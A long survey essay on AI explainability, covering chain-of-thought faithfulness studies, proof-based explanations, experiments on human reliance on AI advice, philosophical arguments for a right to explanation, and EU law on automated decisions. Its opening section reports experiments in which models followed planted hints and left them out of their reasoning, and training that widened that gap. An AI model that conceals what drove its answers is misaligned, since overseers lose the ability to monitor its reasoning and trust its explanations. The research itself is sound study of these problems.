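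Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on hard science questions that each model could usually answer without help. Some hints stated a wrong answer outright in the data surrounding the question. All eleven models chose that answer more often with the hint than without it, and often did not mention the hint. GPT-5.5 followed a hint without mentioning it 38 percentage points more often than it chose the same wrong answer with no hint. For two other models the gap was only 3 points.

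Other hints required a calculation, such as a sum whose result pointed to one of the options. For most models, the rate of following these hints without mentioning them dropped to about the chance level. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of the harder hints, but almost always said so. A likely reason is that many models cannot do the calculation without writing it down, so the hint has to appear in the text. This does not fully explain the result, because the models also tended to write down calculations they could have done silently. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that training gave the models this habit, and they warn that other training could remove it.

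The measured rates of acknowledgement depend a good deal on the hint and the scoring method. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a model scored the reasoning as acknowledging hints about unethically obtained information 79.4 percent of the time, but hints that appealed to consistency only 35.5 percent of the time. For hints that appealed to the user's opinion, the same model gave a rate of 53.9 percent, while a different scoring procedure gave 97.3 percent. Much of the gap between those two rates must come from different standards for what counts as an acknowledgement.

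Researchers can also plant a cause in the reasoning itself. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes inserting thoughts such as "I should avoid Lincoln" into a model's train of thought. DeepSeek-R1 normally gave the expected answer 99.7 percent of the time, but only 26.4 percent after an extreme thought of this kind. When asked to explain the change, it disclosed the inserted thought in 5.1 percent of cases, rising to 35.3 percent when the thought was more plausible. A model's later explanation may therefore omit reasoning that affected its answer.

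*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes how training can produce this gap. The researchers rewarded a model for correct arithmetic and gave it hints that were right three times out of four. The model increasingly followed the hints, even the wrong ones, but rarely mentioned them. Four changes to the training procedure made it mention the hints much more often.

In all these experiments, the researchers know one real cause of the answer because they planted it. An explanation that omits this cause is clearly incomplete, but the rest of an explanation that includes it may still be invented. An ordinary question has no planted cause to check the explanation against. For example, a language model that reviews loan applications might mention every planted hint in a test but never mention that it treats some surnames worse than others. The bank could discover this by changing the surnames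 on applications, but only if it thought to test them.

### Explanations that shorten a proof

In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues proposed judging an explanation by how much it helps someone prove that a model works. Suppose a small transformer has to report the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs. Running the model on all of them would prove its exact accuracy, but that proof would be very long and require no understanding of the model.

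Suppose the proposed explanation is that the model gives most of its attention to the largest number and copies that number to the output. A program can use this to save work. For each of the 4,096 pairs of numbers, it checks how much more attention the larger one gets. For each of the 64 numbers, it checks how strongly the model copies it. It then calculates the most harm that the leftover attention to smaller numbers could do. This gives a guarantee of the form "the model is right on at least *b* percent of inputs". An explanation is good if the proof is *compact*, meaning that it takes little computation, and if *b* is close to the model's true accuracy.

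This test is useful because a wrong explanation cannot produce a false guarantee. If the model gave most of its attention to the first number in the list, the check on pairs would give poor results and *b* would be low. Gross and colleagues tried 102 kinds of proof on small transformers that find the largest number. They found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees.

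A low *b* does not necessarily refute an explanation, because trained weights contain many small irregularities and a short proof has to assume that they all add up in the worst possible way. Gross and colleagues regard this as a main obstacle to using the method on larger models. A high *b* does not show that the explanation is the only one, since a different explanation might give an equally short proof. The method also needs a specification of a correct answer, so it cannot show that a bank's decisions are right. A bank could still use a proof to show that a simple formula stays close to its model's score.

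### A hypothesis and a test

All these methods are better at exposing bad explanations than at confirming good ones, which is true of most scientific tests. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) builds this into its definition of an explanation, which consists of a hypothesis about what some part of a model does and evidence that the hypothesis is true. The hypothesis and the evidence can be written for different readers. A patient who can't read clinical trials can still understand that beta-blockers reduce stage fright by slowing the heart, and a pharmacologist can check the trials. A heatmap or a list of feature scores does not qualify by itself, because it contains no claim about the model that could be false.

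Merry and colleagues accept two main kinds of evidence for a claim about part of a model. One is a mathematical derivation, which is conclusive but works only for fairly small or simple parts. The other comes from removing, varying or replacing the part and observing the effect, which can cover complicated parts but may miss unusual inputs. Both kinds of evidence are about the model, not the world. The asthma rule would count as a true hypothesis about the pneumonia model, even though it would be a terrible guide to treating patients.

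The bank's small network allows the mathematical kind. For the applicant whose income is 3.4 times her rent, the bank can offer the hypothesis that her risk score rises by 0.012 for every 0.01 added to her debt ratio. The formula shows that this is exactly true for any debt ratio between 0.12 and 0.56, because both hidden units are active throughout that range. Below that range the hypothesis fails, and extending the same straight line down to zero debt gives an error of up to 0.17. The explanation is therefore an approximation, but if the bank states its range and maximum error, the applicant can see whether it covers the debts she is thinking of paying off. For a large network, the bank would need to prove such limits with a solver or estimate them from many runs.

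Single causal claims, such as the one about 5,400 euros less debt, are even easier to check, because running the model once settles them. It doesn't matter whether the claim came from a counterfactual program, a language model or a guess by the clerk, just as it doesn't matter who supplied the certificate for a shortest route. Durán and Jongsma's regress doesn't arise, because nobody has to trust the program that suggested the claim. Robbins comes close to accepting this when he says that explanations could serve as a "hypothesis generator" for scientists. He means hypotheses about skin cancer, which researchers would test on patients, and hypotheses about the model are much easier to test.

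His translation argument is stronger against a claim to have found the one true account of how a model works. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists a common overstatement in which researchers find *a* circuit that produces a behaviour and then claim to have found *the* circuit that causes it. No current test justifies that step for an ordinary trained network. Merry and colleagues do give what they consider a complete explanation of one model, PREDICT, which doctors in New Zealand use to estimate the risk of heart disease. But PREDICT is a type of regression, so people could already read it.

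Méloux and colleagues question whether we need a single explanation. Physicists can use either the Lagrangian or the Hamiltonian formulation of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Likewise, a loan applicant can use either of two explanations of a loan model if they make the same predictions about every change she could make. But explanations of networks may match on everything researchers have tested and still differ on a new hospital or a new kind of applicant. For this reason, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers state in advance which questions an explanation should answer, report how uncertain the answers are, and compare them with what the same method finds in a random network.

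The loan officer can therefore get tested answers to the questions he thinks to ask, such as whether a different postcode would have changed the score. For a large opaque model, he still can't get a short list of reasons with an assurance that it includes every important one.

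## Does an explanation help a person tell right outputs from wrong ones?

A loan officer with a well-tested explanation of his bank's model still has to decide whether to follow the model on each application. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations rarely help with such decisions, although many researchers expected them to help people follow a model when its reasons were good and overrule it when they were bad. According to the paper, an explanation helps with a single decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer, and whether it describes how the model found the answer matters much less.

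They illustrate this with two systems that explain their answers by highlighting text. One is asked where Albert Einstein was born. It answers "Ulm, Germany" and highlights the supporting words in a trusted source, so a reader can check the answer at a glance. The other is asked whether a film review is positive. It answers yes and highlights the opening lines, where the reviewer praises the special effects. Those lines may have caused the output, so the explanation may be faithful. But the reviewer later calls the film terrible, and a reader can discover this only by reading the whole review, which the system was supposed to make unnecessary.

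An unfaithful explanation can be more useful for checking an answer. The first system might have produced "Ulm" from memory and searched for a supporting sentence afterwards. The sentence then wouldn't show how the system got its answer, but it would still serve as a certificate that the answer was right.

Even a poor system is useful if people can verify its answers. Fok and Weld imagine an image classifier that is right only 10 percent of the time, but whose explanations always let people see whether it is right. Someone who classifies 80 percent of images correctly alone would accept its right answers and do the rest herself, for an accuracy of

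0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82 percent

Researchers say a person and an AI show *complementary performance* when they do better together than either does alone. Fok and Weld list 29 earlier tests of explanations. In five of them, the explanation let people verify the answer, and all five showed complementary performance. Of the other 24, 21 did not show it. The remaining three did, but they also showed it when people saw only the AI's answers and how confident it was, without an explanation. Fok and Weld already knew the studies' results when they sorted them, so this pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

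### Fake hotel reviews

A popular task in this research is to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Paid writers who had seen only the hotel's name and website wrote the fakes. *Dissenting Explanations* (2023) cites an earlier finding that people get at most 62 percent right, while a simple learned model gets about 87 percent. Highlighting words in a review can show what the model relied on, but it can't prove the writer never stayed at the hotel.

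Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, gave each of 200 people 16 of these reviews. Participants judged each review, saw the AI's advice and then judged the review again, earning 12 cents for every correct decision. Half also saw the words LIME had identified as important to the model.

| | Advice only | Advice and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
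| Correct after the advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| Took the AI's answer when it was right and they had been wrong | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong | 71.9% | 69.5% |

The AI was 86 percent accurate on its own test data, but Schemmer and colleagues chose the reviews so that it was right about exactly half of them. Someone who always took its advice would have scored 50 percent, so the participants were sensible to be wary. We can't tell from the experiment how they would have used advice that was right 86 percent of the time. The first column therefore doesn't prove that an accurate system can fail to help anyone, though people sometimes cite it as proof.

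Highlighted words made people more willing to take correct advice, though this result was only just statistically significant. The highlights had no clear effect on how often people resisted wrong advice. Accuracy rose by 2.5 percentage points with the highlights and fell by 1.6 without them. Schemmer and colleagues suggest that people may have learned something from the highlights about what fake reviews look like. The highlights therefore gave a small benefit even though nobody could use them to verify an answer, but people still did little better than chance.

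Telling people how accurate the model is may help more than explaining its outputs. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed an earlier experiment with hotel reviews and distinguished relying on the AI too much or too little overall from relying on it for the wrong reviews. People who saw heatmaps and people who saw the model's accuracy were about equally good at relying on it the right amount. Those who saw its accuracy were better at relying on it for the right reviews, presumably because a heatmap doesn't show how often the advice is correct.

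Fok and Weld also object to calling reliance a mistake whenever the advice turns out to be wrong. Suppose two loan applications are identical and the model recommends approving both, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. An officer who follows both recommendations has reasoned the same way each time, and no explanation could have told him which borrower would default. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether he had good reason to expect the model to do better than he would.

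### Recruiters with a better assistant

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua studied professionals instead of members of the public. He hired 181 recruiters to review 44 job applications each and choose the candidates who were good enough at mathematics to interview. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so he knew the right answers. Some recruiters worked without AI. The others used one of three AI assistants, and he told them in advance how accurate theirs was. The first 12 applications were practice, and the results cover only the other 32.

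| Assistant | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| Right 75% of the time | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| Right 85% of the time | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| Always right | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

(These figures add the study's estimated effects to the average for recruiters without an assistant.)

Dell'Acqua concludes that a better assistant can lead to worse decisions, because people stop paying attention. The evidence that decisions get worse is weak. The difference between 75.4 and 74.4 percent could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). On a second measure, which gave more credit for confident correct answers, the recruiters with the weaker assistant did better, but this result was borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis).

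The difference in time is much clearer. Yet recruiters with the 85 percent assistant spent about as long on each application as those with no assistant. So it would be more accurate to say that the weaker assistant made people work harder than usual, rather than that the better one made them inattentive.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the company would have done better without the recruiters, since the 85 percent assistant alone would have scored more than ten points higher than the recruiters who used it. Even recruiters with the perfect assistant, who knew that it was right more than 99 percent of the time, overruled it in about 15 percent of cases. Collins also notes that the instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. For example, they described one assistant as performing "very well" and the other as performing "well", and the wording may have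 affected how hard people worked. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the difference in time.

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks, and results were better in tasks that involved creating content. Pairs tended to outperform the better partner when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI. Because the comparison is with the better partner, people may still have done better with AI than they would have alone, as the recruiters did.

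### The cost of checking

It is tempting to blame laziness for such results, but not checking can be a reasonable choice. Suppose a right answer is worth *b* to someone, the AI is right with probability *q*, and checking its answer takes effort worth *c*. If a check always finds and corrects a mistake, it is worth making when

(1 − *q*) × *b* > *c*

The central idea of the mathematical model behind Dell'Acqua's experiment is that a more accurate AI can lead to less accurate decisions. Suppose a right answer earns a person 10 cents, and checking takes effort they value at 2 cents. If the AI is right 75 percent of the time, checking earns them an extra 2.5 cents on average, so they check everything and get every answer right. If the AI is right 85 percent of the time, checking earns only an extra 1.5 cents, so they follow it blindly and get 85 percent right.

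The assumption that a check always works is unrealistic for the recruiters, who were right only 72 percent of the time without help. They couldn't verify a candidate's mathematical ability from an application. Looking longer gave them only a second opinion, which was usually worse than the assistant's.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, apply the same reasoning to explanations. They think people weigh the effort of solving a problem or verifying the AI's answer against what they stand to gain. On this account, explanations failed to reduce over-reliance in earlier experiments because they did not make checking easier. Reading a list of important features takes effort, and afterwards the person still has to solve the problem.

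In five experiments, 731 people had to find the way out of a maze with the help of a simulated AI. The explanation was a highlighted path, which people could trace to see whether it crossed a wall. It made little difference in easy mazes, where solving the maze was about as quick as checking the path, but in hard mazes it made people rely less on the AI's wrong answers. The effect was weaker when the explanation was harder to follow. People also relied less on wrong answers when they could earn more for correct ones.

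Explanations work unusually well for mazes. Fok and Weld point out that even there, a highlighted path that crosses a wall shows only that this path is wrong, and another route may still exist. They also expect that a path to one exit would not help people decide which of three exits is closest, because it would not show the routes to the other two. In tasks such as predicting who will repay a loan, paying people more or giving them more time can't make an answer verifiable.

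### Explanations written by language models

Readers may take a language model's fluent explanation as a sign that its answer is right. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large experiment in which explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether they were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the text cited sources, which they can look up, or when the explanation was inconsistent with itself, which they can notice without knowing the right answer. Both findings fit the account in which reliance depends on how much effort checking takes. But designers can't rely on inconsistencies, because a better model will probably contradict itself less often.

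The same review describes a test, with 400 participants, of three ways to make people more careful: a permanent warning, highlighting of words the model was uncertain about, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each method reduced over-reliance in at least some cases, but they generally did not make people better at telling good advice from bad. A warning can make people distrust everything the model writes, including what is true. Some participants became more confident after wrongly relying on the model or wrongly ignoring it.

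*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who said they relied more on an AI system also tended to use its explanations more often. People who used the underlying evidence tended to say they relied on the system less. The correlation between reliance and use of explanations was weak (0.26, or about 7 percent of the variation), and it is unclear which causes which. Reading explanations may make people trust a system, or people who already trust it may be content with its explanations while sceptics look at the evidence.

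Explanations may still protect people from relying too much on a system when it gets worse. In a 2024 experiment by Nicolas Spatola, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either answers alone or answers with explanations. Those who got answers alone relied on the chatbot more, and continued to do so after its answers became less accurate.

### Accuracy and final decisions

Philosophers who defend opaque models often argue that good results are what matter. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, replies that even someone who cares only about results should consider more than a model's accuracy. In high-stakes settings, a person usually decides whether to act on the output, often because the law requires human oversight. If that person ignores good advice or follows bad advice, an accurate model may not improve decisions.

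He cites Schemmer and colleagues and Dell'Acqua, but their results support him less strongly than he suggests. A better example from his paper is a 2019 experiment by Ming Yin and colleagues, in which a large difference in a model's stated accuracy changed people's behaviour less than it should have. People agreed with the model 81 percent of the time when told it was 95 percent accurate, and 75 percent of the time when told it was 60 percent accurate.

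Buijsman's argument works against choosing a model by its test score alone. It is less effective against London, because the results of a clinical trial like the Swedish one on breast screening already reflect any mistakes radiologists make in using the program. Buijsman accepts that his argument gives no reason to replace an opaque system with a less accurate, explainable one if the opaque system still leads to better results despite these problems.

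The argument also depends on explanations improving decisions, and Buijsman admits that feature scores and counterfactuals have made little or no difference in most experiments. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) likewise write that explanations have rarely produced the expected benefits. Buijsman replies that participants who saw feature scores or counterfactuals were no better at predicting what the AI would do. He infers that they never came to understand the AI, so the experiments are weak evidence of what real understanding would achieve.

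Understanding a model might help a person tell right outputs from wrong ones, but Fok and Weld have reason to doubt that it would be enough. They cite studies in which readable models led to no better decisions than opaque models with post-hoc explanations. Someone could memorise the weight a model gives to every word in a hotel review and still not know whether the writer had stayed at the hotel. Understanding a model is more useful for finding faults that affect many cases, as the doctors did with the asthma rule. Fok and Weld exclude that use from their thesis, which is only about people deciding single cases with an AI's advice.

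Buijsman is more persuasive when he recommends changing what the AI does. One system for sepsis suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best reduce the doctor's uncertainty, but leaves the diagnosis to her. She can then explain her decision using the test results, without referring to the model. In a Swedish study of breast screening, a radiologist and an AI read each scan independently, and either reading could lead to further examination. In both cases, nobody has to guess whether a finished answer is wrong.

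### An AI that argues for its answer

Some philosophers would keep the recommendation but replace the explanation with a justification. They propose pairing an opaque model with a second AI that generates arguments that the model's output is correct. These arguments could draw on medical evidence, moral principles and the patient's own values.

They imagine a man with advanced cancer whose doctor is inclined to recommend chemotherapy. An AI recommends palliative care instead, partly because of his ethnic group. A faithful explanation would mention his ethnicity, which might lead the doctor to reject the advice. But sharing food with his community is one of the things he values most, and chemotherapy would probably give him mouth sores and take away his appetite. The AI had used his ethnicity as a proxy for how much he values sharing food. The doctor had overlooked this information in her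 notes, and a good argument for palliative care would point it out.

This proposal fits Fok and Weld's thesis well. The doctor can check the argument by asking the patient how much food matters to him, even if the argument doesn't reflect at all how the model produced its output.

The obvious objection is that an AI built to defend every output will also defend the wrong ones. Supporters of the proposal compare system A, which is right 99 percent of the time and gives no reasons, with system B, which is right 80 percent of the time and argues for its answers. They say people should not always follow A when the two disagree, because B's argument might contain decisive evidence that A has made one of its rare mistakes.

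They are right that this can happen, but B's argument would have to be very good. Suppose the question has two possible answers and the systems make mistakes independently. When they disagree, the odds that A is right are

(0.99 × 0.20) : (0.01 × 0.80) = 0.198 : 0.008, or about 25 to 1

B's answer is more likely to be right than A's only if B's argument is of a kind that appears at least 25 times as often when B is right as when it is wrong. A laboratory result that rules out A's answer could meet that standard, but persuasive writing could not if B writes just as persuasively when it is wrong.

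The supporters have three replies to the worry that people will fall for bad arguments. The first is that a genuine justification still supports its conclusion even if people sometimes can't tell it from a bogus one. This is true, but a doctor needs to know whether the justification she has been given is genuine.

The second reply is that developers should also make the model reliable, so that it has fewer wrong answers to defend. That would reduce the number of bad arguments but also give people less reason to check each argument. If the AI were right 99 percent of the time, a check in the earlier example would be worth only a tenth of a cent.

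The third reply is the strongest. People are worse at noticing gaps in their own reasoning than at finding mistakes in other people's, which is why scientists review each other's work. An argument from the AI could show a doctor what she has missed, and she could look for faults in it. But in the language-model experiment, explanations increased reliance on wrong answers as well as right ones. A hospital would therefore have to compare doctors who see the argument with doctors who see only the recommendation or the evidence, to test whether the arguments prevent more mistakes than they cause.

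Unlike a reviewer, who can disagree with the author, this second AI also always argues for the model's recommendation. Designers could have it argue against the recommendation as well. *Dissenting Explanations* tested something similar with 20 hotel reviews, 8 of which the main model had labelled wrongly. Some participants also saw an explanation from another model that disagreed. This reduced their over-reliance without lowering their overall accuracy, although they still couldn't verify which model was right.

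## Which decisions need reasons even when the output is correct?

Explanations may do little to help a loan officer catch a model's mistakes, but a refused applicant may have a claim to reasons even if the refusal is correct. Robbins thinks her claim depends on the decision and the harm it could do, not on whether a person or a machine made the decision. He demands an explanation when his daughter hits her brother, because someone got hurt, but lets it go when she suddenly starts dancing and can't say why. He thinks a general rule that AI must be explicable is as mistaken as requiring children to be explicable in everything they do.

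By this test, many opaque models need no explanation. A bank's fraud detector may lock a card until the customer confirms a payment, which is annoying but easy to fix. Another of Robbins's examples is a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was 93 percent accurate, compared with 73 percent for human operators, and on average 30 seconds faster. He argues that it can't cause harm, because an operator who gets no alert is no worse off than before. In a footnote he mentions a colleague's worry that operators might come to assume there is no cardiac arrest unless the program detects one.

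Someone might want reasons for a refused loan but not for a mole diagnosis, even though a missed melanoma can kill and most refused loans do far less damage. Part of the difference is that a biopsy can check the diagnosis, while nothing can check the refusal. The people involved also have different interests. A doctor and her patient both want the truth about the mole, and the patient can't change it by arguing. A bank applies its own policy to an applicant whose interests differ from the bank's. The applicant might have met the policy if she had known about it, and she may think it is wrong.

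### Why a correct refusal may still need reasons

In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a model that rated schoolteachers and helped to decide whom to fire. Teachers who were fired could find nobody to explain why. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) argues that cases like this violate a right to an explanation. She bases the right on people's interest in *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to influence the rules they live under, plan how to meet them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. The right applies to institutions, with or without AI, that have power over people who can't realistically avoid them, so a bureaucracy with secret rules violates it too.

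One objection is that people need only evidence of unfairness, which is easier to provide than an explanation. Vredenburgh replies with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every application included a personality test and every employer turned him down. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a complaint of discrimination. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family. If they were told only that they had scored "red", they wouldn't know what the employer thought the score measured, so they could hardly argue that the test measured it badly.

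She thinks institutions owe a general description of their rules and the reasons for them, along with facts about what tends to bring about the result a person wants, such as what helps borrowers repay. She doesn't think they have to describe every step of a decision, because that would be expensive and few people could follow it. For an opaque model, she suggests getting the rules from a simpler model that imitates it, but such a model can mislead people, as the law school's straight line did.

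In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, Vaassen (2022) imagines a program called GOV-1 that uses a questionnaire to pick the best applicants for government jobs, more reliably than any human team or rival program could. GOV-1 is fair, people trust it, and rejected applicants can ask for another review, but nobody knows how it weighs the answers. A student who wants to work for the government therefore can't tell whether to aim for higher grades, go abroad for a year or keep her post in the student union. Vaassen concludes that GOV-1 undermines her autonomy, her ability to shape her life according to her own goals, even though its choices are correct.

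This student needs the information years before she applies, so an explanation in a rejection letter would come too late. She doesn't need all of it. It would help her to know that almost nobody gets in without a degree, but not that a Twitter name without numerals slightly improves the chances of one small group.

The example assumes that GOV-1 would still choose well if everyone knew its criteria. Suppose it favours members of debating clubs because they tend to be confident speakers. If students knew this, ambitious ones would join debating clubs whether or not they were confident speakers, and membership would become a worse predictor of confident speaking. Vredenburgh sees a similar danger in university rankings, and recommends telling people what causes good results rather than which proxies the institution measures. That works if the model relies on causes, but learned models often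 rely on proxies.

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar (2022) argues that institutions owe explanations mainly to the public and only partly to the person affected. He imagines a town that selects 1,000 residents at random to issue fines for littering, notifies only them and keeps no record. One of them orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. You can't find out whether he has any authority, and Lazar thinks he therefore has none, even though the town appointed him. In Lazar's view, power is legitimate only if a reasonably competent citizen could find out that those who hold it have a right to it and are following the rules.

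Such a citizen doesn't need an explanation of every decision. They may only need to know which rules a system applies, what data its developers trained it on, whether a tiny change in the input would reverse its decisions, and who is responsible for it. An organisation could answer most of these questions from its own records and tests, without understanding the model's weights.

Both philosophers use the Australian "Robodebt" scandal as an example. The government used an automated system to find people who had been overpaid benefits. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for six months and then nothing for six months seemed to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including those in which she had correctly claimed benefits. Anyone who learns this rule can see what is wrong with it, but the rule was simple arithmetic,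 not a learned model. Because many of the debts were wrong, the scandal is good evidence that reasons help people find mistakes, but much weaker evidence that people need reasons for correct decisions.

People also need reasons in order to contest a decision. If the bank has recorded the applicant's debt incorrectly, she can show this as soon as she sees her data. If the figure is right but she thinks a loan for a car she needs for work should count for less, she has to know how the debt affected the decision. Buijsman sees no good substitute for an explanation here. He considers a scheme in which people propose a different rule and the organisation has to show that its own is better, but he thinks this would be hard to apply to an opaque model because nobody knows exactly what rule the model follows. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) also bases explanation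 rights on the value of contesting decisions when courts use AI.

### Do people meet this standard?

A common reply is that we don't expect people to explain what happened in their brains when they made a decision. A hiring committee, for example, may just tell a candidate that her references were unconvincing. Vaassen accepts this and asks for equally rough explanations from machines. He isn't holding AI to a higher standard, because his argument would apply just as much to a human committee that kept its criteria secret.

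The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure adds that institutions make up for some of the gaps in what individuals can say about their own thinking. Courts publish judgments and hear appeals, and government departments review their own decisions. A committee may still give a false reason, as the admissions officers who cited "leadership" did. But once it has put a reason in writing, a rejected candidate can look for others who got in with worse references.

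Another reply is that organisations could publish facts about the system instead of explaining individual decisions. Buijsman describes frameworks, including one he proposed in 2024, under which organisations would disclose a system's goals, how its developers turned those goals into technical requirements, and how well it meets them. People could then object to a system that pursues the wrong goal or makes too many errors. This would satisfy much of what Lazar asks for. It would do less for a refused applicant, because she can't tell from an error rate of 5 percent whether her own refusal was an error. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, makes a similar division in *What goes into an explanation?*, where it tells organisations to consider both how they govern a system and what happened in a particular decision.

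Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that people usually have no right to an explanation, because it is usually unnecessary, impossible to obtain, or a worse way of getting what they want from it. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjust decision, but consider these cases too rare to support a right. It is hard to know how rare they are, because nobody would discover them without explanations. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, would also judge automated decisions by their outcomes, which is easier when a system diagnoses a mole than when it refuses a loan.

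In 2025 Robbins still held that some decisions need reasons, but he argued that post-hoc explanations of opaque models have no ethical value because they don't supply those reasons. He compared them to an outside committee's guess at why a hiring committee chose someone, based only on the applications and the result. The guess may be plausible even though the outsiders never spoke to the people who decided. In hiring, people argue about the criteria themselves, so a list of features that influenced the model doesn't help unless someone can say why those features should matter.

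This is persuasive as a criticism of organisations that present a list of SHAP values as their reasons. But Robbins mainly considers whether an explanation gives the *user* of a system more control. Vaassen's student wants to know what she can do, and the refused loan applicant can act on the bank's tested claim that 5,400 euros less debt would have been enough. That claim doesn't show that the bank's policy is fair, so the applicant would still need the bank's own reasons to dispute its fairness.

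Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking in Europe's GDPR and AI* concludes, much as he does, that a right to explanation is feasible only with interpretable models because post-hoc explanations are too unreliable for contesting decisions. That is probably true for someone who wants to contest all of a model's reasoning, but it is too strong for single claims that people can test.

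### Keeping the model out of the explanation

Buijsman accepts most of the arguments for giving reasons, but he doesn't conclude that hospitals and banks must give up opaque models. He wants people to be able to explain the final decision without referring to the model. This is hard when the model's output is practically the decision itself, such as "refuse this loan", and easier when the model does another part of the work, like the sepsis system that suggests tests while the doctor makes the diagnosis.

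His most useful example for a bank is a health insurer that uses a model to screen claims. If a claim scores high enough, the insurer pays it automatically. All other claims go to employees, who are told only that the cases are complicated and evaluate them without the model's help. They approve many of them. An employee has examined every rejected claim and can give the customer the actual reasons. The model can only approve claims, and the insurer checks a sample of its approvals to make sure the model is still accurate.

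A bank could approve its safest applicants automatically and send everyone else to loan officers who never see the score. Each refusal would then come with an officer's reasons. But the model would still affect who gets a loan. Suppose that two groups of applicants are equally likely to repay, and that the model automatically approves 80 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other. If the officers approve half of the remaining applicants in each group, the final approval rates are

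0.80 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 90 percent

0.40 + 0.60 × 0.5 = 70 percent

The officers treat both groups alike and may explain every refusal honestly, yet the groups' approval rates differ by 20 points because of the model. No refusal letter would reveal this, so the bank would still have to check the model by comparing approval rates for the two groups. Officers may also realize that they only receive files the model declined to approve, which could make them more suspicious of the applicants.

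Buijsman assumes that nobody needs to contest an approval. That is reasonable for an insurance payment, but a borrower who gets a loan she can't afford may wish someone had looked at her application more carefully.

### What the law asks for

European and American law mostly demand reasons when an institution refuses someone something, and checked results when software helps with a diagnosis.

| Law | What it covers | What it demands |
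|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | Automated decisions that seriously affect a person | Reasons for the decision |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on certain high-risk systems, such as credit scoring | Reasons for the decision, including the AI's role in it |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Refusals of credit | Reasons for the decision |
| US medical device law | Software that counts as a medical device | Checked results |

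None of them makes it a condition that anybody understand the model's internal calculations.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where such decisions are allowed, the person affected can usually demand human review and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". *Explaining Opaque AI Decisions, Legally* (Mostowy, 2020) describes how lawyers disagreed for years about whether this included an explanation of a single decision.

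The EU's Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that people refused a contract because of an automated credit assessment can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The case (C-203/22) involved a mobile phone company that refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically rated the customer a poor credit risk. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is sufficient. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different data about them would have changed the result. If a firm claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

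So the bank's statement about 5,400 euros less debt is close to what the Court had in mind. It is less clear whether a few such statements describe the "principles" of an opaque network. A bank that knows its model only through tests may struggle to state those principles.

In 2022 Vaassen worried that organisations could avoid these duties by giving a human a minor part in the decision. The Court made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

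Vaassen also complained that the draft AI Act promised explanations to the organisations using AI but not to the people affected. Article 86 of the final Act, adopted in 2024, partly fills this gap. It covers decisions based on most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including those for hiring and assessing people's credit. If such a decision seriously affects someone in a way they consider harmful, they can demand a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies even if a human made the final decision, so it covers cases that the GDPR may miss. It doesn't cover AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a medical device, such as a program that reads mammograms.

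Under the Act as adopted, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, and in 2026 both the Parliament and the EU governments backed 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems listed in Annex III. The Commission's proposal did not change the date of Article 86, which is in a different chapter, but it did postpone the section that defines high-risk systems. A bank could therefore argue that none of its systems counts as high-risk until December 2027, and that nobody can use the Article 86 right before then.

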